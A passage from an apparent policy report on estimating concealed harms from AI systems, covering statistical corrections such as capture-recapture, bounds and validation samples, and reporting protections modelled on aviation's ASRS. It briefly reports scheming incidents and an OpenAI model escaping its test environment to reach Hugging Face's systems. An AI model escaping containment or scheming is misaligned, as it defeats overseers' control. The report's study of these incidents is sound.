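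*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* sets out four conditions for a capture-recapture estimate. The population must be closed, researchers must be able to match cases across the lists, the lists must be independent, and every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list. Concealment violates the last condition. If two lists give an estimate of 1,000 harms and users keep another 4,000 entirely to themselves, the estimate is still 1,000, although 5,000 harms occurred.

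The table shows how this and other problems affect the invented estimate.

| Situation | First list | Second list | On both | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 200 | 150 | 30 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Users never report another 4,000 harms | 200 | 150 | 30 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Those 4,000 each have a 1% chance of reaching each list | 240 | 190 | 30 | about 1,500 | 5,000 |
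| Both lists draw on the same news | 200 | 150 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Researchers miss a third of the matches | 200 | 150 | 20 | 1,500 | 1,000 |

The third row shows that the method fails even if concealment is imperfect. A few of the hidden harms reach each list, but hardly any reach both, so the estimate rises only to about 1,500.

The fourth row is the most likely outcome for AI incident databases. Agarwal and Nene found that the AIID and AIAAIC collect reports in similar ways, and the OECD's monitor also relies on news. All of them will probably include a lawsuit that makes headlines and miss an event that no journalist covers. The large overlap makes the lists look nearly complete. In the example, the lists contain 250 different harms, and their overlap gives an estimate of only 50 missing, when 750 are.

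Official registers have the same problem. According to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, when the Norwegian police and labour inspectors learn of a death at work, the doctor who examines the body probably hears about it too. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often also responsible for notifying other registers. Such links make the estimate too low.

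A capture–recapture estimate can also be too high. A user who fears for their account might post about a harm anonymously instead of complaining to the company. If many users did this, a list of posts and a list of complaints would overlap less than independent lists would. In the example, an overlap of 10 would give an estimate of 3,000. Researchers therefore can't treat the estimate as a safe lower bound.

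A third list lets researchers measure some of the dependence between the other two, but they still need an assumption about the cases on no list. They often assume that the first two lists are related in the same way among cases on the third list as among cases missing from it. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which estimates deaths in the Gaza war, relies on an assumption of this type.

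In another invented example, list C contains 100 harms. Of these, 20 are also on both A and B, 20 are on A only, 20 are on B only, and 40 are on neither. The odds ratio, which measures how strongly being on A is associated with being on B, is (20 × 40) ÷ (20 × 20) = 2. Among harms missing from C, 30 are on both A and B, 90 are on A only, and 100 are on B only. If the odds ratio is also 2 for these harms, the number of harms on none of the three lists is 2 × 90 × 100 ÷ 30 = 600. If it is 10, the number is 3,000.

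The recorded data fit both answers equally well. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that, in general, models that fit the data identically can give arbitrarily different totals. It concludes that researchers who can't justify an assumption for their data should not publish an estimate. Concealment makes the usual assumption hard to justify, because list C contains only harms that somebody was willing to disclose.

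The method can still be useful when nearly every case has some chance of being reported. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) applied it to a database that resembles the AI databases in that a single team compiles it, partly from news. The database recorded 1,562 deadly incidents from 2014 to 2025. Zens and Sigman sorted the sources for each incident into four lists: international organisations, governments, charities and the media. Their model divides incidents into hidden types, each with its own chance of appearing on each list, so it can allow for large shipwrecks being reported by every kind of source.

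The model's estimate is that between 2,170 and 2,952 deadly incidents occurred, so the database had captured 53% to 72% of them. The true number is higher if media reports repeat other sources in ways the model does not capture. A boat that sank without survivors or witnesses had almost no chance of reaching any list, and the model can account for such a sinking only if it resembles the incidents that were listed.

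No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied capture–recapture to AI incidents. Researchers could try it with the scheming incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected from X and the matching entries in the AIID. The result would be an estimate of how many incidents users were willing to make public.

### Bounds instead of a single number

A more cautious approach is to report every value that the data allow. The economist Charles Manski developed it for surveys with missing answers, starting from an identity:

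share harmed = (share who answered × harm rate among them) + (share who did not answer × harm rate among them)

Suppose that 40% of 10,000 users answer a survey and 2% of those report harm. That is 80 people, or 0.8% of all users. The survey doesn't show how many of the 6,000 who did not answer were harmed, so the true share could be anywhere from 0.8%, if none of them were, to 60.8%, if all of them were.

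Surveying a million users at the same response rate would not narrow this range. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that such bounds are the tightest possible without further information or assumptions.

Analysts can narrow the range by making assumptions about the people who did not answer. If nonrespondents suffered harm between one and five times as often as respondents, their rate is between 2% and 10%, and the rate for all users is between 2% and 6.8%. Stronger assumptions narrow the range further but make the conclusion less credible, which Manski (2026) calls the "law of decreasing credibility" in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. He considers the most common assumption, that answers are missing at random, rarely credible outside ideal experiments.

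The estimate depends on whether unobserved cases are assumed to have a higher or lower rate than observed ones. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) applied the method to Illinois early in the pandemic, when about 0.5% of people there had taken a test. Without an assumption about untested people, the infection rate could have been almost anything. They assumed that untested people were infected no more often than tested people, because doctors mostly tested people with symptoms or known contacts. Together with assumptions about test accuracy, this put the infection rate between 0.1% and 51.7%.

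When users have reasons to conceal harm, the reverse assumption is more suitable, that silent users were harmed at least as often as those who spoke. This raises the lower bound but doesn't change the upper one. In the invented survey, the upper bound falls only if we also assume that silent users were harmed at most five times as often, and no evidence about AI users supports that limit. As a rough comparison, the French pilots who were afraid to tell their examiner about symptoms were almost four times as likely as the others to score in the confirmed-disorder range (24% against 6%). A limit of five is therefore not absurd, but it could easily be too low for a system that people are desperate to keep.

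The widest bounds hold however many people refuse to answer, because they require no assumptions about those people, but they do depend on respondents telling the truth. If half of the harmed respondents in the invented survey denied being harmed, the true rate among respondents would be 4%, and the limit of five times that rate would allow 20% among nonrespondents. The top of the narrower range would then double to 13.6%.

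*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (February 2026) examines whether failures cause harm more often when systems run with less human oversight. It briefly proposes using Manski's bounds to account for incidents missing from the AIID. Analysts would measure the relationship in the recorded incidents, then put an interval around it that widens with the share of incidents that go unreported. The paper gives no formula for the interval and computes none. Analysts would also need to know the unreported share, or at least a limit on it. Survey researchers know how many people did not answer, but an incident database has no count of unreported incidents. Without a limit, if 20 of a chatbot's million users report harm, the number harmed could be anywhere from 20 to a million.

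Mengesha and colleagues come closest to a working application. They treat the number of harms in a database as a minimum and build a central estimate from other sources. They then choose an uncertainty factor, *u*, and divide and multiply the estimate by *u* to get the ends of a range. An estimate of 1,000 with a factor of 5 gives 200 to 5,000. If the plausible range covers more than two orders of magnitude, such as 100 to 20,000, they recommend giving no estimate. They have no formal model for choosing *u*, so the reliability of the range depends on the analyst's judgement of how much could be hidden.

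### Weighting and selection models

Researchers often correct a survey by giving more weight to the kinds of people who seldom answer. In inverse-probability weighting, each respondent's weight is 1 divided by the chance that someone like them responds.

Suppose an invented chatbot has 5,000 light users and 5,000 heavy users.

| | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the survey | 2,500 (50%) | 1,000 (20%) |
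| Report harm | 25 | 60 |
| Weight | 2 | 5 |
| Estimated number harmed | 50 | 300 |

The raw answers suggest that 85 of 3,500 people, or 2.4%, suffered harm. Weighting raises the estimate to 350 of 10,000, or 3.5%.

This method needs variables that explain who responds, such as how much each person uses the chatbot. Within each group, harmed and unharmed people must be equally likely to answer, and they aren't if harmed people conceal what happened. If harmed heavy users answered only 10% of the time, the 60 who reported harm would represent 600 people, and the true share would be 6.5%. *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates*, a study of surveys in seven African countries, notes that researchers can't check from the data whether the condition holds.

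Selection models, which the economist James Heckman pioneered, allow for a link between silence and harm. They use one equation to predict whether a person responds and another to predict whether they suffered harm. They also estimate whether unmeasured factors, such as attachment to a chatbot, affect both. To do this reliably, researchers usually need a variable that changes the chance of a response but does not affect harm.

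People who know or suspect that they have HIV are less likely to agree to a test in a survey, which biases estimates of prevalence. Some interviewers are better than others at persuading people to take the test, and the interviewer's identity is unlikely to be related to whether a person has the virus. *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates* (McGovern, Bärnighausen and colleagues, 2015) therefore uses the interviewer's identity as a variable to correct for this bias. *On Doubly Robust Estimation with Nonignorable Missing Data Using Instrumental Variables* (2023) suggests using interviewers' years of experience for a survey in Botswana.

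A researcher can also create the variable by offering people different payments at random. Suppose 20% of users answer a survey for $5, and 2% of them report harm. In a second random group, 40% answer for $50, and 4% of them report harm. The users who answer only for the larger payment must then have a harm rate of 6%, so reluctant users were harmed more often.

The other 60% would not answer for either sum. If their rate is also 6%, the overall share is 5.2%. If the rate keeps rising by four points with each further fifth of the population, the overall share is 10%. A selection model estimates the rate among these people by assuming a pattern, often one based on the bell curve.

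*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of random payments in a Norwegian survey about work. Using official records that covered the whole population, the researchers found large differences in employment outcomes between people who answered and people who did not. Their model, which allows for more than one hidden reason to take part, gave estimates closer to the truth than the other methods they tried.

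Some selection models use no extra variable and rely entirely on the assumed pattern. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) checked one such model by adding a variable for how easily people could get online to take an American political survey. The estimated link between responding and the answers changed by at most about 0.05, on a scale where 1 is a perfect link. This is reassuring for political surveys, but people's reasons for skipping them may be much less closely tied to what they would have answered than users' reasons for hiding a harm are to the harm itself.

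A provider could create a suitable variable by showing a prominent reporting button to a random half of its users. This would reveal something about users who stay silent because reporting is a nuisance, but little about those who are afraid, because the button wouldn't reduce their fear. Promising a random half that no report will affect their account would address the fear of personal loss directly. The provider couldn't do the same for the fear of shared loss unless it ran two versions of the chatbot, because it would have to keep the chatbot unchanged for one half of its users while leaving the other half unsure whether theirs would change.

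The HIV surveys also have the advantage that a person who agrees to a blood test can't hide the result. In a survey about AI, a user who agrees to answer questions could still deny that anything happened.

### Multipliers

The simplest correction is to multiply the number of reports by the ratio of true to reported harms in a closely studied group. If researchers find that a group suffered 100 harms and reported 5, the multiplier is 20.

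The multiplier used to estimate total harms from reports is 1 divided by the probability that a harm is reported, so it applies only to groups that are equally willing to report. Suppose a study finds that users of an office assistant, who wouldn't mind losing it, report 1 harm in 20. If users of a companion chatbot file 50 reports, an analyst who applies the same multiplier of 20 will estimate 1,000 harms. But if those users report only 1 harm in 200, the correct multiplier is 200 and the true total is 10,000.

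Multipliers vary widely between studies of drug reactions and can differ even within one database. Zens and Sigman estimate that records include slightly more than 60% of the smallest deadly incidents in the Mediterranean and about 75% of larger ones, which implies multipliers of about 1.6 and 1.3. The multiplier for AI probably also varies by company, since *Whose Risks Count?* finds that incident databases over-represent large English-speaking firms.

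A multiplier can also go out of date. When suspensions frightened users of the invented system A, the correct multiplier rose from 100 to 250. If under-reporting in the AIID is growing, as Trout and colleagues suspect, a multiplier from an earlier year would be too small today.

### Surveys that hide individual answers

Some surveys let people admit something without revealing it to the interviewer. In one form of *randomised response*, each person rolls a die in private. Those who roll a one must say "yes", those who roll a six must say "no", and everyone else answers truthfully. A "yes" therefore proves nothing about the person who gives it, but researchers know how many to expect:

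share saying "yes" = 1/6 + (4/6 × true share)

If 22% of users say "yes" when asked whether a chatbot has harmed them, the true share is (0.22 − 0.167) ÷ 0.667, or 8%.

The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error around the 8% is about 4 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for a direct question that everybody answers honestly. Researchers would need about five times as many respondents to match that precision.

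The method also depends on people following the die. Someone who rolls a one may not want to say "yes" to something that did not happen to them, and a cautious person can say "no" whatever the die shows. If a tenth of respondents always said "no", the share of "yes" answers would fall from 22% to 19.8%, and the estimate would drop from 8% to 4.7%.

In a *list experiment*, researchers ask people how many statements on a list are true of them, without asking which. A random half see four harmless statements, such as "I have used a chatbot to plan a meal". The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "A chatbot has encouraged me to harm myself". If the average count is 1.70 in the first group and 1.78 in the second, the difference of 0.08 implies that the sensitive statement is true of 8% of people.

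A list experiment asks people how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. Adding the sensitive statement must not change how people count the others. The four harmless statements must also be well chosen, because someone for whom all four are true can't count the sensitive one without revealing it. If answers typically differ from the average by about 1, a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, which is too large to measure a share of 8%.

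Validation studies, which compare such answers with a known truth, have had mixed results. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, asked people in Mississippi how they had voted in a 2011 referendum on an anti-abortion measure, then compared the answers with the official result. Direct questions greatly underestimated the vote against the measure. The list experiment came closer, and randomised response was closer still.

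Höglinger and Jann (2018) ran a stricter test in *More Is Not Always Better*, comparing people's answers with their actual behaviour. They let online participants cheat in dice games for money, then asked whether they had cheated. The version of randomised response with forced answers did no better than a direct question. Another version led more cheaters to confess, but also produced false confessions from honest players.

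Both designs address AI users' fear of personal loss. A provider can't suspend someone over a "yes" that may have been determined by a die roll. In the inequality for reporting, *p* falls to zero for a respondent who understands and trusts the procedure.

Neither design reduces *s*, the chance that a report leads to a restriction for everyone. A user who wants to protect a companion chatbot may worry about how the company or a regulator will use the survey's published total. One answer among thousands barely changes that total, so a user acting alone has little reason to lie. But users who share this goal can coordinate, as they did in the GPT-4o campaign, and anonymity makes it easy for them all to answer "no".

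Researchers can detect coordinated denial only in extreme cases. With the die, at least a sixth of people should say "yes" even if the system has harmed nobody. If only 15% said "yes", the estimated harm rate would be −2.5%, which is impossible. In a large sample, that result would show that people had ignored the instructions. Smaller amounts of denial would look the same as a safe system.

### Checking a random sample

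A *validation sample* is a random sample of cases that researchers check without relying on voluntary reports. Unlike the other corrections, it directly measures the reporting probability in the population of interest.

*Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many of 1,029 breast cancer patients in the Atlanta area had a recurrence. The analysis counted 64 confirmed recurrences that hospitals had already reported. Reviewers then read the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients and found 31 recurrences, of which hospitals had reported 12. The probability that hospitals reported a recurrence was therefore about 12 in 31, or 39%.

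The estimate of the total uses both sources:

total = reported cases + (rate among sampled people without a report × number of people without a report)

The random sample included 188 of the 965 patients without a confirmed report, and 19 of them (10.1%) had had a recurrence. Applying that rate to all 965 gives about 98 unreported cases. Adding the 64 reported cases gives a total of about 162, with a 95% interval from 130 to 204. The random sample alone gives a similar estimate but a wider interval, from 113 to 206, because it does not use the other hospital reports.

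The formula works however biased the reports are. Even if the hospitals had left out all the most serious cases, the random sample would still have included them in proportion. A random sample also corrects the bias in capture–recapture, because a hidden harm is as likely to be in the sample as a reported one. In the invented case, 200 harms are on a list and 4,800 are not, including the 4,000 that users will never report. If researchers check a random 5% of all conversations, they should find about 250 harms, of which about 10 are on the list. The usual formula then gives the correct total, 200 × 250 ÷ 10 = 5,000.

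*Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that statisticians generally regard such a design as the only sure way to make two lists independent. The design can also make estimates more precise. Doerfler and colleagues simulated 500 cases among 10,000 people, with a random sample of 1,000. Estimates from the combined formula typically missed the true count by about 52 cases, compared with 65 for the random sample alone and 89 for the standard capture–recapture formula.

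Checking a small random sample of users can greatly narrow estimates of how many people an AI system has harmed. Suppose a chatbot with a million users has produced 20 public reports of harm. Researchers check 5,000 users at random and find that the chatbot harmed 10 of them. That implies about 2,000 harmed users in total and a reporting probability of about 1%. Because the sample contains only 10 cases, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,000 to 3,700, and the reporting probability from about 0.5% to 2%. These ranges are still wide, but the 20 reports alone were compatible with any number of harmed users from 20 to a million.

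Researchers need larger samples to measure rare harms. If the chatbot had harmed 1 user in 100,000, a check of 5,000 people would probably find no one who was harmed. Researchers can check fewer people overall by dividing users into groups, checking more people in the groups where they expect harm, and then adding up the estimates for each group.

*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) lists the conditions for a sample of this kind. People must learn they were selected only after the chance to report voluntarily has passed, so that knowing can't affect whether they report. Researchers must be able to link the results to earlier reports, the check must be accurate, and almost no one can refuse. Ge and colleagues relax the accuracy requirement by correcting for a test's known error rates.

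Users who want to conceal harm may refuse to take part, so the condition on refusals may not hold. If 30% of the 5,000 chatbot users refused and researchers found 10 harmed users among the rest, the share harmed could be anywhere from 0.2% to 30.2%, and the bounds would again be wide. Interviewing a random sample is therefore not enough when some users want to protect the system. The check has to use evidence that users can't withhold, like the footage from cameras on fishing boats.

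When no such evidence exists, researchers sometimes test a correction by hiding cases they already know about. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) uses other features of each crash to estimate how many animal collisions the police failed to label. No crash file contains the true number, so the researchers relabelled a quarter, half or three-quarters of the confirmed animal collisions and compared the method's estimate with the number they had relabelled. The same test on AI incidents could expose a bad method, but it could show that a method works against concealment only if the researchers hid cases in the way users do. They would need a validation sample to learn how users hide them.

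Capture–recapture, weighting and multipliers need a validation sample before anyone can trust their estimates of harms that users conceal. Selection models need one too, unless the extra variable they use to predict reporting leads even the most reluctant users to report, and to do so honestly. Randomised response can work without one if users fear only for their own accounts and follow the instructions. Worst-case bounds are valid without one if respondents are honest, but are usually too wide to guide a decision.

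To draw a validation sample, researchers need a complete list of users or conversations. For most AI systems, only the provider has that list.

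## Protecting people who report: safe harbours and whistleblower channels

Statistical corrections try to make up for missing reports, but another approach is to make people more willing to report. A *safe harbour* is a promise or legal rule that protects people or companies who report in good faith from punishment for what the report reveals. A *whistleblower channel* is a way for insiders to report wrongdoing or danger with protection against retaliation.

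Most safe harbours and whistleblower channels for AI protect researchers' accounts or employees' jobs but don't cover ordinary users. The reporting scheme with the longest record is in American aviation, and anyone can report to it.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of a December 1974 crash in which a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. All 92 people aboard died. NASA's *ASRS* recounts that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines.

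The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates flying and punishes violations. According to its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969), many near collisions went unreported before 1968 because the people involved feared enforcement. The FAA therefore granted immunity to everyone involved in a near collision that someone reported. The immunity did not win pilots' trust. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) describes how contributors to the FAA's study of near collisions came to believe that the agency had manipulated or left out their data.

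When the FAA opened a broader scheme in 1975, most aviation organisations opposed it. *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, says the scheme received no reports in six months, though Eisenbraun refers to a "light flow". In April 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports, with FAA funding. *NASA aviation safety reporting system* records 1,464 reports in the first quarter of operation.

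NASA had no power to punish pilots, which probably helped. But the FAA's deputy administrator also insisted on strong immunity, and the main organisations of pilots and controllers agreed to recommend the new system to their members, so we can't tell from the jump in reports how much having an independent recipient contributed by itself.

Suppose a pilot misunderstands an instruction and descends too early, but lands safely. Under the rules in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), her report goes through these steps:

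1. *Filing.* She sends NASA an account of what happened. A separate strip on the form carries her name and contact details.
2. *Screening.* NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It forwards crimes to the Justice Department and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. It also sends both kinds to the FAA, with the names left in.
3. *Analysis.* An expert reads the report and may contact her for details. NASA does not let its analysts hold jobs with the FAA or airlines at the same time.
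4. *Removal of identities.* NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to her and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify her or the people she mentions. Airports, for example, appear in the database as "ZZZ".
5. *Warning.* If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can act on it, without naming her.
6. *Waiver.* If the FAA learns of the early descent from someone else, such as a controller, she can show the strip to prove that she reported it. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate.

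The waiver has four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unqualified or incompetent. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The pilot must also have filed a report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

Confidentiality keeps the FAA from learning about the pilot's mistake through her report, and the waiver limits the penalty if the FAA learns about it another way. The FAA states that the system has never had a breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

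### What fifty years of reports can show

By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA says the reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight. Eisenbraun lists smaller repairs from 1979, including the resurfacing of a runway that became dangerously slick in the rain. These examples show that reports led to changes, but NASA acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable.

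A report also doesn't guarantee action. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Airline crews had told ASRS about helicopters flying too close there, according to ABC News reporting quoted in *ABC NEWS’ ASRS data revealing, but there’s more…*, a post by the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions. One regional jet's crew described a near collision with a helicopter in 2015. NASA can pass on such warnings but can't order anyone to change a flight path.

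The FAA advises against using reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System to estimate trends or how common different hazards are. Some people have never heard of the system, groups differ in their motives for using it, and people are more likely to report events that seem serious. NASA also does not verify most accounts. Comparisons with flight recorders show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence.

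A trend in reports can be misleading, because the number can rise without flying becoming more dangerous. In the late 1970s the system received a little over 5,000 reports a year. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, at least 20 times as many, because there are more flights and more people know about the system and trust it.

Immunity also biases which mistakes get reported, because a pilot gains more from a waiver if a controller saw the mistake than if nobody noticed it. In the 1970s, at least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. But people also report for other reasons, since about 42% of reports have nothing to do with infractions, according to AOPA.

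### Safe harbours for testing AI

A researcher who tests whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon has to send it requests that its provider forbids. The provider may mistake the researcher for a criminal and close the account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) argued that the fear of suspension or a lawsuit discourages independent testing and the publication of results.

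"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two voluntary commitments for AI companies. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one would protect their accounts from termination. Both would cover good-faith research in the public interest, but the legal one would also require researchers to follow established practices for disclosing security flaws.

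Under the proposal, companies would not have sole discretion to decide what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic had that discretion at the time. A promise of protection reduces a researcher's expected personal loss only if the researcher trusts whoever will interpret it, and a company embarrassed by a finding has a reason to decide that the researcher acted in bad faith.

In 2025 Shayne Longpre, who had led that work, and many co-authors proposed a fuller system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers would describe flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules for testing. Companies would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and protect the people who sent them. A shared organisation would pass each report to other affected developers, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

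Ordinary users are in a weaker position. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) found that some developers have no channel through which users or the public can report harm, and that existing forms do not always capture what happened. Safe harbours for research would not help the woman whose companion chatbot urged her to stop taking her medication. She was not evaluating the chatbot and may never have heard of the practices a researcher must follow.

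A provider could adapt the aviation rules by promising not to suspend an account over a conversation that the user reports to an independent body within ten days, unless the user had deliberately sought forbidden material. The body would give the user a dated receipt to show the provider if its own monitoring later flagged the conversation. A limit on how often each user could receive this protection would stop people from filing a report after every deliberate attempt to break the rules.

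Anonymising an AI user's report would be harder than anonymising a pilot's, because the provider holds the original conversation and a single distinctive sentence could identify the account. The independent body receiving the report would have to summarise the exchange instead of quoting it, or obtain a binding promise that the provider would not search for the user. A summary would protect the user better but give engineers less detail.

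### Channels for employees

Some employees can read complaints or the system's logs, so they may know about harms that users have concealed. The main whistleblower schemes for AI differ in whom they cover.

| Scheme | Whom it covers | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Protection from retaliation | In force since January 2026 |
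| EU AI Office's reporting tool | People who learn of a breach through their work | A confidential channel, with protection under the EU's general whistleblower law | Open since November 2025 |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees of AI companies | Protection from retaliation | Proposed |
| New York attorney general's portal | AI workers and others with information about possible violations | Confidential or anonymous reporting | Open |

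SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, gives whistleblowers only narrow protection. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people eligible. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, the law protects a safety warning only if it concerns a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

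SB 53 might not protect a customer support worker who reports complaints from five people whom a chatbot told to stop their medication. Assessing catastrophic risk is not part of the worker's job, and five complaints may not suggest a danger on that scale. Other employment laws could apply if the company had broken the law.

Wei and Heim note that the California law also set up a hotline through which the public can report incidents. But the law protects only employees from retaliation, so it doesn't stop a provider from closing the account of a customer who calls.

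The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover many more warnings than present law, because it would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security even if nobody had broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the difference with an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether present law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

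Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, for contractors as well as employees, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, was still campaigning for the act to pass in mid-October.

In September 2026, without waiting for Congress, New York's attorney general urged AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The attorney general also invited reports from other people with information about violations, so a user could submit one. Reporting anonymously would protect that user's account as long as nothing in the report identified them.

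Companies have internal channels too. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, but that policy is for staff, not customers.

The case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, shows why employees want legal protection. In 2024 he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns.

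Retaliation is harder to prove in other cases. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that such uncertainty discourages other employees from reporting, because almost nobody can prove why a company fired someone.

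Some insiders' fears reach the public through the press instead. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Such a story can alert the public to a danger that no user has seen, but it is little help in estimating how often AI systems harm people, because it describes employees' beliefs about unreleased systems.

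No AI whistleblower channel appears to have published how many reports it has received. California's attorney general must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027. Those totals will need the same caution as the aviation counts, because a low number could mean that little went wrong, that few employees qualify, or that those who do are afraid to report.

Employees who own shares in their company can also lose money when one of them speaks up, because the share price may fall if the disclosure leads a regulator to block a product. A law against retaliation doesn't compensate the whistleblower or their colleagues for that loss.

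### When users fear losing the system itself

Protection from punishment can matter a great deal to people who fear that reporting will harm them. Just over half of the French pilots said they would report psychological symptoms if a procedure guaranteed no effect on their careers. But such a guarantee does not reassure a user who fears that a truthful report will get a chatbot they value withdrawn.

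A better reporting system can increase this fear. In the earlier example, the woman with the companion chatbot valued making a report at $50, but reporting a shocking conversation would cost her $110, made up of $10 of effort and a 5% chance of losing access worth $2,000. If a new channel ensured that a regulator read every report, and she therefore raised her estimate of that chance to 10%, the cost would rise to $210, even if the channel protected her identity perfectly.

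Pilots rarely lose anything when a hazard they report is fixed. They want a slippery runway repaired because they have to land on it, and the repair doesn't stop them from flying. Aviation's success is therefore good evidence that protecting people from personal loss gets them to report, but it is weak evidence about people who would regard the remedy itself as a loss.

Providers could reduce the fear by promising to try the narrowest change that removes a danger before restricting the whole system, and to publish what they changed and why. AOPA describes an example from aviation in which mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert were blinding pilots. ASRS issued an alert, the operator eventually repositioned the mirrors, and complaints fell without anyone closing the plant.

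If the woman expected such a fix to remove only a quarter of what she values, her cost would fall from $110 to $35 and she would report, but she would stay silent if she expected to lose 40% or more. Her expectation depends on what the provider has done before, so a written commitment might not convince users who remember what happened to Bing Chat or GPT-4o. A published record of reports that led to small repairs would be better evidence.

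A provider could also promise notice before it withdraws a system, so that users have time to save their conversations, look for a substitute or argue against the decision. Notice would reduce their loss without making it less likely. If notice let the woman keep half of what she values, reporting would still cost her $60, more than the $50 it is worth to her. Notice is also hard to defend in an emergency, since a company that learned its chatbot was encouraging suicide could hardly leave it unchanged for three months. But an exception for urgent dangers would cover many of the reports that users have the most reason to withhold.

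Users could have a say in how reports are acted on. ASRS has an advisory committee of pilots, controllers and others, and NASA attributes the system's wide acceptance largely to their efforts. A similar committee for AI could include people who depend on companion chatbots, and it could comment on proposed restrictions. These users might oppose some necessary restrictions, so the committee should be able to advise but not veto.

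### Keeping reports apart from enforcement

The FAA's decision to let NASA collect aviation safety reports suggests a similar separation between reporting and regulation for AI. Users may have less to fear from reporting to a body that can't restrict an AI system. Wei and Heim call NASA's system, ASRS, the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body that is not a regulator. They argue that a single system rarely serves both to learn from mistakes and to hold people accountable, because the threat of a fine discourages the reports needed for learning.

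The objection to immunity is that a regulator can't promise to ignore serious danger. The FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, made a version of this argument in 1979, when a report to NASA still gave immunity to everyone involved in an incident, whoever had filed it. He said that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, but that immunity had prevented another 116. He proposed abolishing the immunity and only keeping reports confidential.

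Bond's critics doubted that immunity was to blame for most of the lost cases. Representative John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, found that about 28% had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether a report existed. Another 40% involved faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. Many in aviation also misunderstood the proposal. The president of the main airline pilots' union warned that nobody would give detailed information if the FAA could then use it to build a case, but Bond had not proposed to let the FAA see the reports.

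The two sides compromised by narrowing the waiver. It now protects only people who can prove they reported, and the FAA can continue its investigation and record a violation. The waiver has never covered accidents or crimes.

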